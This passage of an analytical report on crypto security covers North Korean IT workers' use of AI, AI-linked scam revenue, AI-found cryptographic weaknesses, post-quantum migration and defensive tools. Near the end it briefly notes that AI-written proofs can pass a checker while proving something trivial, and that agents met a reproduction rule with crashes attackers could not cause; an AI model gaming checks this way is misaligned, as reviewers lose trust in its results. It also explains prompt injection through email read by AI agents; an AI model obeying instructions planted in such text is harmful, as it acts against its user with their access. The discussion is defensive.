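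These sanctions mainly concerned workers' pay. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Treasury accused two Russians, Ilya Boykov and Vitold Obertas, of laundering crypto that North Koreans had earned in IT jobs at US companies. Boykov allegedly converted about $3.5 million from 2024 onwards. Kim Ki Hyok, who was also sanctioned, allegedly supervised a group of workers in Russia and made sure they met their earnings targets.

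Individual sums like these are tiny compared with the Binance theft, but the programme as a whole brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to a U.S. Department of the Treasury notice from March 2026 with the same title. Much of that is presumably wages, so the figure doesn't belong in a total of stolen crypto. The danger to a crypto company comes from the access these workers get through their jobs. Some have planted malware and stolen data from their employers, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026), which restates the October notice.

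According to the same article, the Treasury said the networks used emerging technologies, "including artificial intelligence tools", to generate and transfer millions of dollars. This officially confirms that they used AI, but it's too general to show whether anyone got a job by using it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described similar warnings from US regulators in April, with AI tools listed alongside stolen identities and false online personas.

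In March, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a group of these workers known as Jasper Sleet used AI to invent identities, deceive people and keep its access for a long time at low cost. The low cost matters because it would let North Korea place more workers with the same number of skilled people. The article also describes a remote worker who started on 15 August 2025 and lost the job ten days later, after repeated logins from China. AI may help a worker like this get through an interview, but this one's employer caught the deception by checking where the logins came from.

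### Whether AI makes crypto fraud pay better

Some published figures are nearly useless for this question. The headline of AAP's press release *Bitget Anti-Scam Report Shows AI-Related Scams Drive $4.6B in Crypto Losses* links AI to all the money lost to crypto scams in 2024. But the underlying report also counts Ponzi-style projects among the main types of scam. These pay earlier investors with later investors' money, and such schemes existed before computers.

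In January 2026, Chainalysis reported that scams with links to AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without such links. It identified the AI-linked scams by searching the blockchain for payments between scammers and businesses that sell AI tools, such as face-swapping software.

This shows that scammers who buy AI tools earn more, but not that the tools are the reason. Large, well-organised operations have more money to spend on software of every kind, and they would probably earn more without AI too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 large operations take $4 million each and 900 small ones take $400,000 each, and that AI makes no difference to either. If half of the large ones buy AI tools but only 50 of the small ones do, the buyers will average $2.2 million and the rest $600,000, a ratio of 3.7.

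The method could also understate AI's effect. A scammer who uses a free chatbot, or pays for one by card, leaves no payment on the blockchain, so the method counts them as not using AI. A better test would follow the same operations before and after they first bought AI tools, and compare them with similar operations that never bought any.

Chainalysis described the AI-linked scams as more profitable, but it measured their revenue without subtracting what they spent on staff and software. The company sells tracing services to exchanges and governments, so it benefits when they worry about fraud. That is a reason to be careful with its headlines, though the selection problem would be just as serious in a university study.

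The comparison also covers scams, in which victims usually send the money themselves, rather than break-ins at crypto companies. A scammer who contacts thousands of people can earn more if AI raises the success rate from 1% to 2%. A team that spends five months on one exchange needs to deceive only one or two employees, and North Korean hackers could already do that without AI.

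## Whether AI could break the cryptography that protects crypto

No thief is known to have stolen crypto by breaking the mathematics behind its signatures. Thieves have instead deceived employees and exploited bugs, including faults in how wallets such as Coldcard generated keys. If an AI model found a practical way to forge signatures, even careful owners would be vulnerable.

A thief needs only a valid signature to move someone's coins, so keeping the key offline or requiring five managers to approve each withdrawal wouldn't stop a thief who could forge signatures.

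The first thefts of this kind might also be hard to recognise, because they would look like ordinary cases of stolen keys and investigators would search for malware. Emptying famous wallets would crash the price of the stolen coins, so a patient thief might take a little at a time.

This danger doesn't appear in the published accounts of the Breakpoint panel, but a forecast of crypto security over the same 12 months has to allow for it. At $43,000 a coin, all bitcoin is worth about $860 billion. If there were even a 1% chance (an invented figure) of losing all of it, the expected loss would be $8.6 billion, about what thieves took from all of crypto in 2026 up to late October.

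### The October argument over "bunker mode"

People in crypto have worried for years that a large quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones. In October 2026 Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, urged holders to plan calmly for a "bunker mode" in case AI broke signatures before quantum computers did. Haseeb Qureshi of Dragonfly, a crypto investment firm, called this doomerism. He said moving assets was no real solution and asked the networks to prepare protections.

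The case for planning early is that an AI discovery could come with much less notice than a quantum computer. Building a quantum computer takes years and a lot of equipment, and companies tend to announce their progress. A mathematical discovery could go from unknown to usable in weeks, and an attack based on it would run on computers that people already own.

Moving coins to a new address can also help. Most addresses contain only a hash of the public key, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the key. The public key appears on the blockchain when the owner first makes a payment from that address, so coins at an address that has never sent a payment give a forger very little information. Ethereum users tend to keep one address for years, so most active accounts there have already revealed their public keys.

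But Qureshi is right that this doesn't solve the problem. The owner has to reveal the public key to spend the coins, and a fast enough forger could submit a competing payment before the network records the real one. Users can't protect a lending service's contracts this way, and the people who run the service may need to sign with the keys that control it. Even perfectly protected coins would lose most of their value if thieves could empty everyone else's wallets. Scammers could also exploit a rush to move coins by sending out false instructions for protecting them.

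The two proposals are compatible, since a holder can move coins in an afternoon while a network needs thousands of people to agree on new software. But the word "doomerism" is harder to justify now, because less than two months after the argument, two AI companies said they had found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography that people use every day.

### What the AI companies found

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). RSA is an older system for encrypting and signing data that relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. One weakness gets around older protections on RSA signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

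US standards stopped allowing keys of this length for new signatures more than ten years ago. Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum uses RSA to sign payments, so the findings don't let anyone forge a bitcoin payment. Some old keys may survive in crypto companies' other systems.

Around the start of December, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote Anthropic as saying that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Bitcoin and Ethereum payments don't yet depend on lattices, so the result matters to them mainly because lattice signatures are a leading candidate to replace their current ones.

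The third disclosure is much harder to assess. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use. They judged that AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs.

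Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are not an immediate threat to the public. They don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies have not named any scheme and are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates.

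The NSA briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

The NSA sounded more alarmed in a notice it issued alone the same day, which used the phrase "significant threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, but they don't really conflict. The notice described the discoveries together with the existing danger from quantum computers, and the NSA wrote it for operators of classified and military networks. Their information may have to stay secret for decades, and adversaries can store encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. A blockchain payment isn't secret, and an owner who moves coins in time makes the old key worthless.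 Crypto holders therefore have more room to react than a spy agency does, provided they get some warning.

Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third probably could too. The joint statement points out that American labs are not the only ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), said that OpenAI has told its researchers to stop working on cryptography. He thought this would help for only a few months, until open models catch up.

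### Whether Bitcoin's and Ethereum's signatures are affected

Neither the companies nor the agencies have answered this publicly. Both networks sign payments using secp256k1, a 256-bit elliptic curve, the mathematical structure that links each private key to its public key.

The NSA's guidance is only a weak hint. The agency told operators to look for EdDSA, pairing-based cryptography, and elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. That covers the signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum payments, the EdDSA signatures that Solana uses, and the pairing-based signatures that Ethereum's operators use to agree on new blocks. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe any of these as broken, and that none had approval for US national security systems anyway. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm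 in each broad family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure.

On the day of the warning, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda went further, inferring in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap. He also thought the attack must work on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and nobody had announced a big advance in quantum hardware.

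Valsorda said he had drafted the post hastily and was reading between the lines. He listed P-256 and Curve25519, which protect much of the internet, but not secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses. Bitcoin's curve is affected if the weakness applies to every curve of that size, but it might not be if the weakness depends on some special feature of P-256.

Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 "was broken", but warned that cryptographers use this word differently from everyone else. They call a scheme broken once somebody finds an attack meaningfully faster than its designers promised, even if the attack would always need too much computing power to run.

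For a sound 256-bit curve, the best published method of finding a private key takes about 2^128 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 10 trillion years. If a discovery cut the work to 2^100 steps, cryptographers would rightly call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks. The 2^100 and 2^80 figures are illustrations, because nobody has published how much the discoveries reduce the work.

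How Anthropic and OpenAI have acted may be the best evidence of how serious the problem is, because they know what they found. They had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Moving this quickly is expensive and disruptive, so they are evidently worried. But they probably don't think a criminal could use the weaknesses today, because a deadline of several months would then be far too slow.

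Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had also received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Cloudflare sells security services, and Prince may have been giving cautious advice, but his statement is hard to reconcile with a problem confined to an obscure old algorithm. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The article appeared two days before the companies confirmed their findings, though their statement does not describe a practical attack.

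On this evidence, the discoveries quite plausibly weaken 256-bit curves, including Bitcoin's, to some degree. It is much less likely that anyone can forge a Bitcoin signature now. The chance that someone will be able to do so by November 2027 is probably still low, but it is higher than it seemed when the panel met. Outsiders can't estimate it well without knowing which scheme is affected.

### Bitcoin's fall and the $9 billion in losses

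Traders sold bitcoin before they knew the details. It closed near $59,600 on Tuesday 1 December, the day before the government's warning. By Thursday it had hit a two-year low, according to Constantin's *Prince* (2026). When the companies published their joint statement on Saturday, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes. By mid-afternoon it was back near $43,200, down more than 27% since Tuesday, according to figures in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

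Bitcoin holders also reportedly realised $9 billion of losses in two days, which was presented as a reaction to the encryption news. The timing fits, but the three-minute jump is better evidence of a link, because it shows that traders were watching for news about cryptography and would pay more for bitcoin when the news sounded reassuring. They may then have noticed that the statement didn't rule out a problem with elliptic curves.

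Still, the news probably doesn't explain the whole figure. Bitcoin Magazine described "a week of selling" by Saturday, and if it was a full week, the selling began before the warning. Falling prices can also force people who borrowed against their bitcoin to sell, whatever they think about cryptography.

Estimates of realised losses can also include coins that nobody sold. Analysts usually compare a coin's price when it last moved with its price when it moves again, so someone who bought at $90,000 and moved the coins to a safer address in December could appear to have sold at a loss. Analysts try to exclude transfers between one owner's addresses, but they can't always identify them, and the warning gave owners a good reason to make such transfers.

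CoinDesk reported that within hours of the warning, four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoin to newer, more secure types of address. By far the most likely explanation is that the owners were nervous, although the blockchain alone can't show who signed the transactions.

The $9 billion measures what holders gave up by selling, or seemed to give up by moving coins. None of it is known to have gone to a thief, so it doesn't belong in the year's total of stolen crypto.

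### Replacing the signatures

A blockchain can switch to signatures based on different mathematics, but switching is harder than updating a website, where the company changes its software and visitors' browsers adjust. On a blockchain, the network's operators have to accept new rules, wallet makers have to support them, and then every owner has to move their coins.

The new signatures are also larger. A Bitcoin signature takes about 70 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420. Computers across the network have to receive and check each signature, so larger ones mean fewer payments or higher costs.

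Anchorage Digital, Mónica's company, has published a plan to prepare for quantum computers that addresses some of this. It keeps clients' bitcoin at addresses that don't expose public keys, and it runs post-quantum algorithms inside the specialised hardware that guards its own keys. It has also released software for SQIsign, a signature scheme it describes as roughly seven times more compact than Falcon, another post-quantum scheme. SQIsign is promising for blockchains but fairly young. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme from the same broad family, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Their attack doesn't work on SQIsign, but AI models that can find flaws in long-trusted mathematics make its short track record more worrying.

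In its plan, which is partly an advertisement, Anchorage tells clients they don't need to do anything immediately. It also treats the danger as years away, citing 2029 as a date to watch. An AI discovery might bring the danger sooner, and Anchorage can't move its clients' bitcoin to new signatures until Bitcoin accepts them.

Ethereum has the outline of an emergency procedure like the one Qureshi asked for. In March 2024 its co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed that, after a mass theft by quantum computer, the network could reverse the thefts and stop accepting the old type of signature. Many owners could then recover their accounts by proving they know the secret from which their wallet derived the private key. The same approach should work if the thief used AI and ordinary computers instead, as long as the network noticed the theft quickly and the hash functions it relies on were still secure.

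Anchorage's researchers have proposed something similar for Bitcoin, called the Post-Quantum Turnstile. If Bitcoin stopped accepting old signatures, owners who hadn't moved in time would lose access to their coins. The Turnstile would let them prove ownership and switch to a new key without revealing the old one. Anchorage estimates that it could cover the coins whose public keys are still hidden, about two-thirds of all bitcoin.

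For most of the remaining third, worth nearly $290 billion at December's price, the public keys are already visible. A thief who worked out the private keys could prove ownership just as the owners do. The owners have to move their coins before an attack becomes practical, but some can't because they have died or lost their keys. Bitcoin's users would then have to choose between freezing the coins left behind and letting whoever first breaks the signatures take them.

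## What defenders are doing, and whether it can keep up

Replacing a blockchain's signatures takes agreement across its whole network, and developers have started that work. *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026) reported on 3 December that they were setting out timetables and testing new signature schemes. The Breakpoint panel's advice was about the other two routes to theft, deceiving people and exploiting flawed code, and a single company could follow most of it within a few months.

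### Locked-down laptops and meeting new staff in person

According to Basis Desk, Anchorage now requires new staff to onboard in person. Employees can use only company-managed Chromebooks, and they write code on cloud machines.

Meeting new employees in person mainly blocks North Korea's remote workers, who can pass a video interview from abroad but can't turn up at the office. The scheme's organisers could send an accomplice, but that person would risk arrest and have to keep posing as the employee. It doesn't stop attackers from deceiving an honest employee later.

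The Chromebooks help with that. Engineers can usually install whatever they like on their laptops, which often also hold credentials for company systems. The two known deceptions at Binance, a fake download and a fake coding test, took advantage of this to put malware on engineers' computers. Both would probably have failed at that step on a Chromebook that runs only approved software. But an engineer could still copy a coding test into the cloud workspace and run it there, which might be worse if the workspace can reach the company's other systems. The arrangement works best when each workspace is temporary and can reach only what one job needs.

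Mónica estimated that these measures cut Anchorage's internal exposure by 90% to 95%. It's unclear what he was measuring, and the figure doesn't show that theft became 90% less likely. Suppose a company has 20 ways in and closes 18 of them. An attacker who tries one at random and then gives up is 90% less likely to succeed. But the group that robbed Binance lost its access in June and came back in September, and such a group would look for the remaining two. A 90% lower chance of theft is therefore plausible for opportunists, who are the attackers Coates expects more of, but probably much too optimistic for North Korea.

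Mónica also warned against connecting company email to AI agents, because of prompt injection. Anyone can email a company, so an agent that reads the inbox takes in strangers' text along with its user's instructions, and current models can't reliably tell the two apart. If the agent follows instructions an attacker has put in an email, it acts with whatever access its user has given it, and no employee has to make a mistake. Keeping agents out of the inbox prevents prompt injection by email. A company that wants the convenience could let the agent read email but require a person to approve each action, which is safer than full access but depends on that person paying attention.

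### STRIDE and the figures Coates gave

Coates recommended STRIDE, a security standard for DeFi services on Solana. The Solana Foundation pays for the programme, and the security company Asymmetric Research runs it. They announced it on 6 April 2026, days after the Drift theft. Solana Compass' *Asymmetric Research Publishes First STRIDE Findings After 12 Weeks Auditing Solana Protocols* treats the theft as evidence that checking only the code leaves a lot exposed.

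Basis Desk describes STRIDE as an 18-point standard that covers more than 74% of the value in Solana DeFi. But the published standard, Asymmetric Research's *Security control framework*, lists 42 controls in eight groups, though it gives the total as forty. Coates may have meant a shorter version, 18 may be a count of something else, such as services assessed, or one of the two articles may have misreported the number.

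The 74% is best treated as Coates's own figure. It isn't in the Solana Foundation's launch announcement, *Raising the Bar on Solana Ecosystem Security* (2026), which came out before the programme had results to report. "Covers" is also ambiguous, because it might include services that have only applied, those that assessors have scored, or only those that have passed.

Few of the services assessed in the first 12 weeks had strong defences, according to Asymmetric Research's *The State of Solana Security* (June 2026).

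| Practice | Share of assessed services |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive logging and alerts | about 17% |
| Advanced plans for responding to an attack | about 17% |
| Mature security for staff, devices and keys | about 13% |
| Software builds that outsiders can verify | about 13% |
| Advanced safeguards within the program itself | about 9% |

The percentages would fit four, three and two services out of 23, though some larger groups would fit too. These teams had volunteered for an outside review, so the rest of Solana is probably worse. The teams tended to score themselves higher than the assessors did. In some cases, a single key that could move funds or change important settings was stored on an ordinary disk.

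Asymmetric Research sells security work, so it benefits from finding problems. But its sponsor exists to promote Solana and would presumably have preferred better results, which makes the findings more believable. Some of the teams may have improved since June.

The Solana Foundation funds round-the-clock monitoring for services that pass the assessment and hold more than $10 million, and mathematical proofs of correctness for those with more than $100 million. Its emergency response network is open to everyone but gives priority to services that hold more. This is a sensible way to protect the most money, but it does much less for the smaller projects that Coates said were newly exposed. Those projects mostly get a checklist and some free scanning tools. If a few large services hold most of the value, the programme could cover 74% of the money while leaving out most of the projects.

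Coates also credited the foundation's AI systems with averting more than $5 million in losses over the previous month. The systems reverse-engineer live smart contracts, working out what a program does from its compiled form, so they can check contracts whose developers never published readable code. The $5 million is presumably the amount put at risk by the flaws they found. Thieves might never have found some of those flaws, so the true saving could be much lower. But even half of $5 million would be a substantial saving for one blockchain, since thieves took $21.5 million in the 34 exploits that CertiK counted across all of crypto in November. Checking the claim would require a list of the flaws and how much money each one exposed.

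### Spending caps and circuit breakers

Several of STRIDE's controls are meant to reduce losses after a thief has got in. A spending cap limits how much money can leave in a given period. A circuit breaker automatically stops some or all payments when something abnormal happens, such as an unusually large outflow or a mismatch between what a service holds and what it owes.

If a service caps withdrawals at *L* dollars an hour and its team needs *T* hours to stop a theft, it can lose at most about *L* × *T*. A hypothetical service that holds $300 million and caps withdrawals at 2% an hour could lose about $18 million if its team took three hours to respond. Without a cap, it could lose everything in minutes. CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?* says the quickest defence is to limit how far one failure can spread. This is also one of the few defences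 that work whether the thief used AI, a stolen key or a deceived employee.

The cap has to be somewhere the thief can't bypass it. The thieves at Binance skipped the normal withdrawal process and went straight to the signing service, so a cap on withdrawals there couldn't have stopped them. A cap within the signing service would have been harder to bypass. Binance had an internal alert before most of the money left, which is a strong argument for letting software stop payments without waiting for a person.

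The argument is even stronger for smart contracts, because most exploits finish in a single transaction, so only a rule in the contract itself can act in time. In June, most of the emergency controls that the STRIDE assessors found were single manual switches that shut down the whole service.

Caps also have drawbacks, which may be why so few services had good ones. A cap would have trapped many of the investors who rushed to leave Aave in April, and people who know about a cap have a reason to withdraw earlier. An attacker might set off a circuit breaker to freeze a market. Whoever can raise the cap or switch off the breaker also becomes a target. STRIDE recommends that nobody be able both to change settings and to move funds, and that important changes take effect only after a public waiting period. Drift had removed its waiting period shortly before the theft.

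### AI that looks for flaws first

Defenders can use the same models as thieves, but they haven't always had the same access to the best ones. According to DL News' *‘AI-based super attacker’ threat looms*, Coinbase and Binance tried to get Claude Mythos Preview after Anthropic restricted it in April, while most of the crypto industry couldn't use it.

Restricting a model gives a head start only to the companies allowed to use it, and a small lending service was unlikely to be one of them. The service could still check its code with public models, which were good enough to exploit many contracts. A better bug-finder might not have helped Binance against a fake advertisement and a fake job interview.

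One of the most detailed accounts of defensive AI in crypto comes from the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the foundation's security team ran many AI agents at once on the code Ethereum depends on. Some agents proposed specific ways the code might fail, some tried to make it fail, and others independently checked the results.

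The agents found real bugs. The one the team has made public let anyone remotely crash a validator (a computer that helps confirm transactions), taking it offline until its operator restarted it, according to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation’s AI Agents Found a Real Validator Bug*. As described, the bug could disrupt the network but not directly move anyone's money.

Finding candidates took the team little effort. Most of the work went into sorting them, since most were wrong, duplicates or outside the project's scope. The team's main rule was that nothing counted as a finding until someone else could run a self-contained program that reproduced the failure in the real code. Agents sometimes met this rule with crashes that an attacker couldn't cause in the live system. One kind of crash happened only in a version built for testing, and another needed a value that no outsider could get into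 the system.

Baxevanis withheld the team's own success rates but cited an Anthropic project in which an agent produced roughly 1,000 bug reports. After ranking and expert review, about 86% of the reports in the top group were correct.

The agents were also bad at finding bugs that depend on a sequence of steps, each of which is allowed on its own. Baxevanis considers these the most expensive bugs. This is a serious weakness for DeFi, where a thief might borrow, trade and withdraw in an order that the designers never considered. To address this, the team had agents suggest promising sequences and then run them through a conventional testing tool.

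Thieves also have to sort true findings from false ones, but they have less sorting to do. They care only about flaws they can profit from, and they can run an exploit on a private copy of the blockchain to see whether it moves money. Defenders can run the same test, but they also have to deal with flaws that cause other kinds of damage, write fixes that don't break anything else, and read the reports strangers send them.

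That last job has grown a lot. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through its reward programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. An AI agent now sorts them for about $2 each and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. At that rate, it would disagree with a person on about 210 of the 1,390. That may be acceptable if the agent only ranks the queue, but it would be risky if the agent rejected reports that nobody else reads.

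zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic code, had a similar experience. Its AI system quickly found real flaws in several projects, including a library for multi-party computation, the technique that protected Binance's Ethereum wallet. It also missed flaws that the company found later. zkSecurity calls this irrelevant for attackers and defenders alike. That is right about attackers, who can be content with the flaws they find, but a defender can lose everything through one that the tool missed.

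### What a mathematical proof covers

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued in September 2026, as he had in a May essay, that AI can help prove whole software systems correct. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) called this contrarian at a time when most people were talking about how easily AI finds flaws.

In formal verification, a programmer states a property in precise mathematical language, for example that nobody can withdraw more than their balance. They then write a proof that the code has this property for every possible input, and a separate program checks each step. Testing can cover only some of the inputs. Proofs used to take experts so long that few projects could afford them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make them so much cheaper that people might not need to read AI-written code if it came with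 a proof.

A compression library called lean-zip is a good example of both the promise and the limits. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, reports that the developer Kim Morrison built it with Claude Code in about two months, using Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. If *C* compresses a file and *D* decompresses it, the main theorem is

*D*(*C*(*x*)) = *x*

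for every file *x* smaller than one gibibyte. No amount of testing could establish that.

Automated testing found two bugs but no memory flaws in 105 million trials. One bug was in the software that runs Lean programs. The other was in a part of the library that the proofs didn't cover, and an attacker could use it to make the library stop working. The theorem also covers only what *D* does with files that *C* made, so on its own it implies nothing about a file that someone else designed to cause trouble.

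Formal verification of smart contracts has the same limits. A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down, so the Solana Foundation's announcement goes too far in describing formal verification as a guarantee of correctness. Baxevanis warns that an AI-written proof can pass the checker while proving something trivial or weaker than its readers assume. A proof may also apply to a mathematical model of the contract, with nothing to show that the code on the blockchain matches it. The Ethereum Foundation's agents had more findings survive review in formally verified code of this kind than in mature, heavily audited code.

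A proof about a contract also assumes that the people with special powers over it are acting as they intend. The Foundation lists Squads Multisig, a program that requires several people to approve a transaction, as formally verified. A proof could show that such a program never moves money without enough valid signatures, but the thieves at Drift got enough by deceiving the signers.

If the right property had been specified, a proof might have prevented the Truebit theft, which exploited a pricing flaw, and perhaps the Liquid theft. It would not have stopped anyone at Binance from running a fake coding test. Flawed contracts account for most thefts but little of the money stolen, so even perfect contracts would have prevented only a small part of the losses.

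According to MEXC, Buterin wants developers to divide software into a small core that has to be correct and a larger outer part that runs with very few permissions. AI would help prove the core correct, and mistakes in the rest would do limited damage. This is more realistic than proving everything, and it would have suited Binance, where one deployment credential eventually led to the signing service. Someone would still have to decide what belongs in the core and who can change it.

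### Whether defenders will catch up

Buterin sees the attackers' current advantage as temporary and expects defences to end up stronger than before. According to MEXC, he cites Mozilla's view that a program has a finite number of security flaws and defenders now have a realistic chance of finding them all. Schneier is also optimistic in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, noting that AI is getting better at fixing flaws as well as finding them.

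Mitchell Amador of Immunefi expects attackers to have the advantage for three to four years, and defenders after that. Optimistic forecasts often follow this pattern. His is compatible with Mónica's, since attackers would have the advantage for the whole year to November 2027.

On 24 November, six days after Decrypt's story, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a better reason to doubt the forecast. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), but said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar attacks, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The centre has no crypto product to sell, and it was describing attacks it had seen rather than predicting new ones.

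But only about 13% of the Solana services in the June results had mature practices for staff, devices and keys. The centre's finding also covers organisations of every kind, most of which have no smart contracts, and careful password management doesn't fix a pricing error in a lending contract. The attackers the centre described were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, so safeguards and restricted releases had not stopped them from using AI.

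On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). This fits the British account of a rise in the autumn. The warning is weaker evidence about crypto because it covered infrastructure generally, and because a campaign can target many organisations without getting into them.

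People often argue that defenders will lose because attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes this argument, and Galois sells formal verification, the alternative to endless patching. If a program has 20 flaws and a defender has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 20 is only 36%.

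An attacker has to find a flaw that the defender missed. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the remaining ones will be hard for either to find. The advantage then goes to whoever looks first. With a new contract, that should be the developer, who can check it many times for a few dollars before anyone deposits money. CryptoSlate notes that OpenZeppelin has released tools that help AI agents write contracts from audited components, so new code may contain fewer flaws.

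Defenders may never check old contracts for flaws. *The Patch Anza Had to Ship Blind*, by defendor, reports that a growing share of the thefts that used flawed code in the first half of 2026 hit contracts more than a year old. Cheap AI searches would produce this pattern, but the share could also rise because there are more old contracts every year.

Old contracts are often hard to fix even when someone finds the flaw in time. A browser maker can send a repair to millions of users overnight, but the code of some smart contracts can't be changed, so the only remedy is to persuade everyone to move their money to a new contract. Others let an owner replace the code, but a thief who gains the owner's access can install a version that sends them the money. A waiting period before new code takes effect protects users from this, but it also leaves a known flaw open for days, while anyone can read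 the proposed repair and work out what is wrong. STRIDE allows emergency exceptions if a service defines them in advance, which requires a team with the time to plan for them.

Many of the most exposed contracts have no such team. An AI agent could check one for a dollar or two and find the flaw, but there may be nobody to report it to and nobody with the authority to change the code. People with money in such a contract can protect themselves only by withdrawing it.
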